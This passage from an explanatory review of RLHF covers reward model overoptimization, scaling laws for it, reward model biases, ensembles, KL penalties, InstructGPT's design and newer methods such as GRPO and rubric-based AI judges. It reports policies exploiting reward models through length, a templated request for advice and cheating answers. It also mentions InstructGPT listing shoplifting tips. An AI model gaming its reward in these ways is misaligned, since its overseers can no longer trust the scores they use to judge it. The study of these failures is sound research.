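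Selecting summaries by ROUGE improved them only a little before they started to get worse. With the reward models, quality peaked later and at a much higher preference rate. Overoptimization can therefore happen with a standard automatic metric as well as with a learned reward. ROUGE did badly even though it used the human-written summary, which the reward models were not given.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than guessing. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of those pairs, down from about 70% on pairs from the supervised model of the same size. Part of that drop occurred because the pairs were harder to judge, since labelers also agreed with one another less often.

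### What the reward model got wrong

To find particular weaknesses, the team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers, who did not know which version was the edited one, compared it with the original, and so did the reward models. The appendix gives these rates of preference for the edited version:

| Type of edit | Labelers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
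|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The reward models matched people on edits that added words but often rejected good edits that removed them, so they were more biased toward length than the labelers were. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures without explaining why, but they show the same pattern. Across all edits, labelers preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the two reward models preferred it 79.4% and 82.8% of the time. For edits that shortened the text, the figures were 76.4% for labelers and 62.6% for the larger model.

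The reward models' scores did change with small changes in meaning. One summary mentioned a crush and then said of the girl, "I don't like her". After a labeler corrected this to say that the writer still liked her, the score rose by 0.64, which nearly doubles the predicted odds that the summary would be preferred.

The team also built pairs in which one version should clearly be better. The table shows how often each reward model chose it:

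| Better version | Worse version | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with the people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| The post's title | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

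The last two rows show inconsistent flaws. The larger model was worse at rejecting a repeated title, and the smaller one usually gave a higher score to a summary with the added question. The posts in the last row came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. But most of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those end with a request for help. The reward model had probably learned that such a request is a sign of a good summary.

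That flaw may help explain the template. The 250-nat policy was trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, and all of its printed summaries end with a request for change, help or advice. Nobody tested the connection, but a policy could exploit this kind of error.

The bias toward length also makes one of the paper's positive results less impressive. On news articles, which it had never trained on, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%). Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labelers' choice 62.4% of the time. The main text also gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's result, but the appendix gives 64.8%, so the number in the main text may be the figure for length, copied by mistake.

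### More data and larger reward models

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data and 1.8 with each doubling of model size. Over the full ranges tested, that comes to about 3 points from data and 11 from model size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single labeler.

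These gains are in accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries. They do not show how well a larger reward model remains accurate when a policy is optimized against it. Testing that would require repeating the overoptimization experiment with many reward models and collecting many human judgments for each.

### Measuring the decline without people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by replacing the labelers with another reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always choosing the response it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

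The gold score rose and then fell, as human preference had in 2020. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ the strength of the decline. (They are α and β in the paper, but this β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000. The second formula is only a good fit to the data, and they acknowledged that it cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

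For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $b\,d$. With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is 1.79, at 20 nats ($d^2$). Lowering $b$ to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.24 and moves it to 41 nats. In the experiments, $a$ stayed nearly constant as the proxy reward model grew, while $b$ fell smoothly. A larger proxy could therefore be optimized considerably further before the gold score began to fall.

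More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not help. The team tried only two policy sizes, and the larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues explained the shape of the curve with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the first, the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, so choosing high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. If the true score and the noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. But if the noise is normally distributed, the true score still never falls, which agrees with what Kwa and colleagues later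 proved about light-tailed errors. Noise can therefore explain why quality lags behind the prediction, but not why it declines. They attributed the decline to the second version, in which optimization produces outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy would keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length had stopped helping.

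Their most surprising result was that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty. A penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, but stopping an unpenalized run at that distance would have given the same gold score. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance.

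The formula also suggests a benefit from labeling in rounds. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each, the total becomes

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Each round contributes $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and adding up all $k$ rounds gives this result. With $b$ at 0.4, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.79 to about 4.3. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which the paper did not test.

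The study depends on how well one reward model represents human preferences. The gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice. The method also cannot detect errors in the labels themselves, such as the labelers' preference for copied sentences in 2019.

### How much more data would delay the decline

Later work has found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

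Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

If the true rewards in a large set of responses are normally distributed, the best of $n$ responses from the set is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above average. $M$ comparisons give a learner information about at most $2M$ responses, so the data limits the gain to about $\sqrt{2 \log M}$ standard deviations. The comparisons can't guide any divergence from the original model beyond about $\log M$ nats.

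They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gold reward, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results for that proxy are therefore too close to determine the exact formula, but they do rule out linear growth with $M$, which explained only 57%. Multiplying the data by 500 raised $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

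OpenAI trained its third reward model on roughly 47,000 comparisons, which gives a $\log M$ of 10.8. This is close to the 10 nats of divergence at which OpenAI typically saw quality begin to fall. The match may be a coincidence, since the theory is only approximate and PPO needs more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, and they list human preferences and trained policies as future work.

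### Combining reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit them all. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists the main ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose three models give a strange summary scores of 5, 4 and −3. The average is 2, but the lowest is −3, so a policy trained on the lowest score would avoid that summary.

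Penalizing disagreement among reward models fails when they all make the same mistake. If they all favor long responses, for example, there is little disagreement to penalize. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained four reward models that differed only in their random seed. Policies trained with the disagreement penalty still wrote responses close to the maximum length, as policies trained with ordinary PPO did. Using the lowest of the four scores gave shorter responses.

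*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles of reward models are less vulnerable to reward hacking when their members start from separately pretrained networks than when they share one. These ensembles still do not eliminate reward hacking, because some failures are common to every member.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters over four rounds of training. The larger models consistently led to better gold scores, and combining models helped more at the larger size. By the fourth round, the combined models had nearly caught up with the 2020 team's simpler approach of training one model on all the data collected so far. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

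### Other penalties

Recent tests of the KL penalty mostly support Gao and colleagues. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter AI judge and checked the results with a stronger judge. The trained model exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

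Removing the KL penalty can still worsen overoptimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the penalty with a reward for variety. The new objective often led to overoptimization, and how much drift a policy could tolerate varied unpredictably with model size. At 6.9 billion parameters, training with the KL penalty remained stable and the policy stayed close to the reference model. These findings are compatible because a penalty can keep a policy from moving too far even if it does not make the reward model more accurate at a given distance from the reference model.

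A more selective penalty might do better, since not all drift is harmful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when the features that the reward model computes from a response are unusual for the supervised model's outputs, which is where the score is least certain. A response in new words would receive little penalty if its features were familiar, while a template like the one in the 250-nat summaries should receive a large one.

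Any penalty that holds a policy near its starting model also preserves that model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with automatically checked answers in which ordinary training had already reduced cheating. Raising β, the penalty's weight, to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulled the policy back toward the starting model's mix of honest and cheating answers, which was worse than the mix training had reached without the penalty.

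## What InstructGPT kept and what it changed

InstructGPT is a group of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues state that their method follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. Like the earlier teams, they trained a reward model on human choices and used PPO to raise the reward model's score. But they applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask a language model to write.

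OpenAI had already extended the method once, from short posts to entire novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) stayed close to the 2020 procedure in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* and arrived at several settings that InstructGPT later used.

### Summarizing whole books

The GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and labelers could not read a whole novel for every judgment. Wu and colleagues therefore split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarized 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received for it. They needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as they needed to judge or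 write the summary for a single step.

Amplification was one of the safety proposals that had motivated the 2019 and 2020 papers. This book-summarization work came closer to it than they did, because people could use the model's summaries of passages to supervise summaries of books they had not read.

The team tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020 and hired two people to read each one. These readers gave slightly over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and over 15% a 5, but their average score was far below that of human-written summaries. Many summaries read like lists of events. The model also misunderstood passages that depend on context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage.

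The project also tested learning from feedback against imitating carefully written examples, a test the 2020 team had considered too expensive. The same trained labelers wrote summaries of passages and compared the model's summaries. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison took less than 2 minutes when labelers did three at a time, while reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, so the advantage of feedback was larger per hour of work than per example.

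Careless Reddit summaries therefore probably don't fully explain the advantage of feedback in 2020. The evidence covers only one model size, one task and one round of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that feedback helps most after a model has learned the basics by imitation.

### Following customers' instructions

OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in the Playground, a web interface to OpenAI's models. Almost half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Others were questions, requests for ideas or messages continuing a chat. Only about 4% were requests for summaries. The team used at most 200 prompts from any one user, and no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

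About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI supplied the human data. The supervised training set paired about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, which are answers that labelers wrote. Labelers also ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. PPO used about 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no labels.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In 2020, labelers had preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those from a model ten times larger. The wider size gap in 2022 overstates the progress between the two projects, because OpenAI had trained the larger 2020 model to summarize but had never trained GPT-3 to follow instructions.

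The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). Its supervised training and PPO together took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

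### The choices side by side

| Design choice | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained GPT-2, 774M parameters | GPT-3-style, 1.3B and 6.7B, after training on Reddit summaries | GPT-3, 1.3B, 6B and 175B, after training on labelers' demonstrations |
| Form of comparison | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Timing of labels | Live; advance labeling also tested | Batched | Batched, mostly on supervised models' outputs |
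| Labeler selection | Freelancers whom Scale filtered with test questions | About 80, kept for speed and agreement with researchers | About 40, screened for agreement with researchers and handling of sensitive content |
| Reward model size | 774M | Same as the policy | 6B for every policy |
| Reward normalization | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs | Mean 0 on Reddit authors' summaries | Mean 0 on labelers' demonstrations |
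| KL penalty (β) | 0.03 for Reddit, 0.1 for news, adjusted during training for style tasks | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate, same size as the policy, starts as the reward model | Separate, 6B, starts as the reward model |
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Batch size | 1,024 for style, 512 for summaries | 512 for the smaller model, 256 for the larger | 512 |
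| PPO passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |

InstructGPT's overall plan comes from OpenAI's 2019 work, and most of its detailed choices come from the 2020 work, including the supervised starting model, the separate value network and the close contact with labelers.

OpenAI paid for the demonstrations used in InstructGPT's supervised stage, whereas the 2020 team had used summaries that Reddit users had already written. This removed one of the team's objections to imitation, that it teaches a model to copy careless work.

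InstructGPT also gave evidence for another objection, that the imitation loss does not measure quality. When the team trained supervised models on the demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data. The reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes, so the team used 16 passes for the supervised models it compared with InstructGPT. PPO training started from models trained for only two passes.

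### Ranking up to nine outputs

In 2019 labelers read four outputs but recorded only their favorite. A full ranking takes more thought, but the labeler has already read the prompt and all the outputs. Before InstructGPT, Wu and colleagues had already asked for up to three comparisons among three summaries of the same text. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine outputs, with ties allowed.

A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team dropped ties. This count overstates the amount of information, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has already implied that A ranks above C.

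At first the team shuffled all the pairs together, treating each as a separate judgment, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each output in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the model could train on the same output eight times at different points in that pass, much like making several passes over a small dataset.

The solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example:

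$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{(w,\, l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, where $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the other. Each term is the same as the 2020 loss. Dividing by the number of pairs $\binom{K}{2}$ gives every prompt the same weight, however many outputs the labeler ranked.

In the earlier example, four outputs have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the labeler ranks them in that order, the three neighboring pairs contribute 0.47 each, the two pairs that are 1 point apart contribute 0.31 each, and the remaining pair contributes 0.20. The average is 0.38. If the labeler ranks them in the opposite order, the average is 1.21, and training moves all four scores at once.

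The method also takes less computation. For a ranking of nine outputs, the network processes each output once and reuses its score in all eight of its pairs, so it computes 9 scores instead of 72. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the reward model no longer overfitted in a single pass through the data and became much more accurate on held-out data, though more than one pass still caused overfitting.

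### One reward model for every size

In the 2020 experiments, each policy had a reward model of the same size. InstructGPT used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three policies, so the largest policy was 29 times the size of its reward model.

The team had tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value network. PPO would also have needed much more compute with a reward model and a value network of that size. In early experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally good policies.

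This was a practical compromise. The 2020 results and Gao and colleagues' experiments both suggest that a larger reward model might have helped if it had been stable. But using one reward model made it easier to see how the policy's size affected the results.

The paper's main text says this reward model started as a copy of the supervised model, but the appendix says the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets of questions and answers, mostly for historical reasons. The choice probably mattered little, since the team found similar results with other starting points.

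### A weaker penalty and shorter training

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 is less than half the 2020 value, but Wu and colleagues had already used 0.02 for most of their runs. Ouyang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and asked people to rate the results. Values of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best. Both extremes did badly, so removing the penalty still harmed quality, even with a much larger model and a wider range of tasks.

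Longer outputs may explain why a lower penalty coefficient worked. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a longer response incurs a larger total penalty for the same average change per token. InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens, compared with 48 in a 2020 summary. This explanation is uncertain because the scale of the rewards also differed between projects.

Training was much shorter than before, at 256,000 episodes in 500 batches, with each prompt appearing about eight times. The team trained on each batch once instead of four times. Longer training did not help the smallest model.

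PPO made the models worse at some public tests, such as translation and reading comprehension. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on GPT-3's pretraining text. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not recover most of it.

### Screening the labelers

Summaries of Reddit posts rarely raise difficult questions about harm, but customers' prompts sometimes do. Ouyang and colleagues therefore screened candidates in four ways:

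- whether they flagged the same text as sensitive as the researchers did
- whether they ranked outputs as the researchers did
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts
- for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech

The informal cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The last question partly substituted for hiring people from particular groups, which the team could not do for legal reasons.

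The group was still small and unrepresentative. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. In 2020, 45% of respondents to a similar survey were American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their models to the preferences of these labelers, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who wrote the prompts. The labelers also had to guess what an unknown customer wanted, whereas the 2020 labelers could read the whole post.

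When producing training data, labelers followed instructions to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, which visibly affected the models. When a prompt asked how to shoplift without getting caught, the largest model offered a list of suggestions. In the final evaluations, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model had learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the finished models.

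The instructions also told labelers to reward appropriate uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model wrote that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The team suspected that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher in general. This resembles the copying in 2019, when training also made models overapply a preference that was sensible in moderation.

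### Agreement among labelers

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues compared this with the 73% agreement between researchers in 2020. The 72% agreement between two labelers on the 2020 training data is a closer comparison because both figures measure labelers. Agreement stayed about the same on a much broader set of tasks, although the two projects used different kinds of questions.

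InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which shows that they were fairly consistent but not that they applied the standard the researchers wanted. Measuring labelers' agreement with researchers, as the 2020 team did, is a better way to detect a shared shortcut like the one in 2019. For InstructGPT, the evidence that labelers applied the researchers' standard comes from the screening, which tested candidates against the researchers' own rankings.

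To test whether the models had learned only the tastes of their own labelers, the team hired a second group of labelers from the same companies and collected no training data from them. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Its members had not been screened, but they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labelers did.

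A test of the reward model gave a similar result. The team divided the training labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of labelers in the four training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the fifth with 69.6%.

These results partly address an objection to both earlier experiments, in which the people who judged the models also supplied the training labels. The objection remains in part because the new labelers came from the same companies and did the same task under similar conditions, and customers might have judged the outputs differently.

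### How often the loop repeated

Ouyang and colleagues write that labeling, reward model training and PPO can be repeated continuously, with new labels collected on outputs from the best policy so far. In practice, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies trained with PPO.

The 2020 experiment had a similar imbalance, so both projects fall between labeling in advance and the regular alternation that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. Nobody trained a version of InstructGPT without repeated rounds, so its success does not show whether they are necessary or even useful.

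The prompts changed more between rounds than the judgments did. Customers rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, which learned only from demonstrations. Once customers began using those models, they supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO. Each model thus helped to collect inputs for its successor. The earlier projects had no such loop because their posts and articles came from existing datasets.

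The book project repeated the full cycle more often. When Wu and colleagues continued training from the previous reinforcement-learned policy, the outputs lost variety, and at one point the model was strongly biased toward summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". They went back to starting every run from the latest supervised model, as the 2020 team had done for its final policies.

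More rounds did not always help. The last 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not rule out a bug or bad luck in that run. Wu and colleagues left open whether updating the reward model during training, as in 2019, would improve the results.

### Preferences and checkable answers

The largest change since InstructGPT is that reinforcement learning often no longer uses human preferences. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on answers that a rule or program can score has become the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning. RLHF still uses a learned reward model for open-ended requests, where no program can decide which answer is better.

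DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes both kinds of training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the first version, R1-Zero, received rewards only for correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because it had found that a policy may exploit one during long training, the overoptimization that the 2020 team had measured. DeepSeek also gave up on reward models that score each reasoning step, partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether it is correct.

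Correct answers were not enough for a finished chatbot. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that DeepSeek trained R1 on checkable problems early and added supervised and preference-based stages at the end to improve the model's use of language. These final stages resemble InstructGPT's method but are only part of R1's training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable by a program whenever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. According to the guide, however, general helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

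Some developers now use rubrics for such tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, which an AI judge assesses one by one before a program combines the results into a reward. A rubric for the Reddit task might include criteria for whether the summary contains the poster's question and whether every statement appears in the post. The 2020 labelers had a similar list of qualities, but they weighed the items themselves and recorded a single preference. Rubrics make the standard visible, but the reward then depends heavily on how good the judge is.

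The separate reward model is therefore still used mainly for training on preferences, and even there DPO is an alternative. Its form is also changing. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment instead of only producing a number, and then uses that model to provide the reward for training a policy.

### The value function and PPO

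Whether to keep a value function is now an open question. Its purpose is to work out which tokens deserve credit for the final score. Suppose that it predicts a score of 0.2 before a certain token and 0.5 after it. The token raised the expected score by 0.3, so PPO should make it more probable. PPO usually combines this change with later ones, using a formula called generalized advantage estimation. Without discounting, which neither the 2020 team nor InstructGPT used, the formula is

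$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the predicted future reward given the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ is any reward received at that token. Lowering λ gives the predictions more weight, which reduces noise but introduces more of their errors.

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. With that value, a change at the end of a 48-token summary keeps about 9% of its full weight in the credit assigned to the first token. At the end of a 1,000-token chain of reasoning, it would keep practically none, so the credit for early tokens would depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions.

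Developers have adapted the method to longer outputs. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a version that uses one λ for the policy and another for the value function, so that the value function can learn directly from final results. *Start Classifying* (2026) lists pretraining the value function among the refinements that recent reasoning systems add to PPO.

GRPO removes the value function, which saves the memory and computing that another large network would need. *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains that GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. But every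 token in a response gets the same credit, even in mistaken steps on the way to a correct answer.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a value function learned more from the same number of samples than methods without one. Omitting the value function saves memory but reduces how much a method learns from each sample, which probably matters more when samples are hard to obtain.

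PPO's policy update has remained in wider use than its value function. *Bringing Value Models Back* calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. GRPO, one of those variants, keeps PPO's probability ratio. However, developers often weaken or drop the KL penalty when training models on checkable answers.

### Human and AI judges

People made all of the comparisons used to train the 2019, 2020 and 2022 reward models. Some large developers still collect comparisons from people, including Meta for its social chatbots.

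Many other current methods use human judgment less directly. People write a rubric that an AI judge applies, or they supply an early set of preferences that a model extends to new prompts. This can make some errors harder to notice, because an AI judge can apply a mistaken standard consistently, and the agreement rates that OpenAI used to monitor its labelers would not reveal the mistake.
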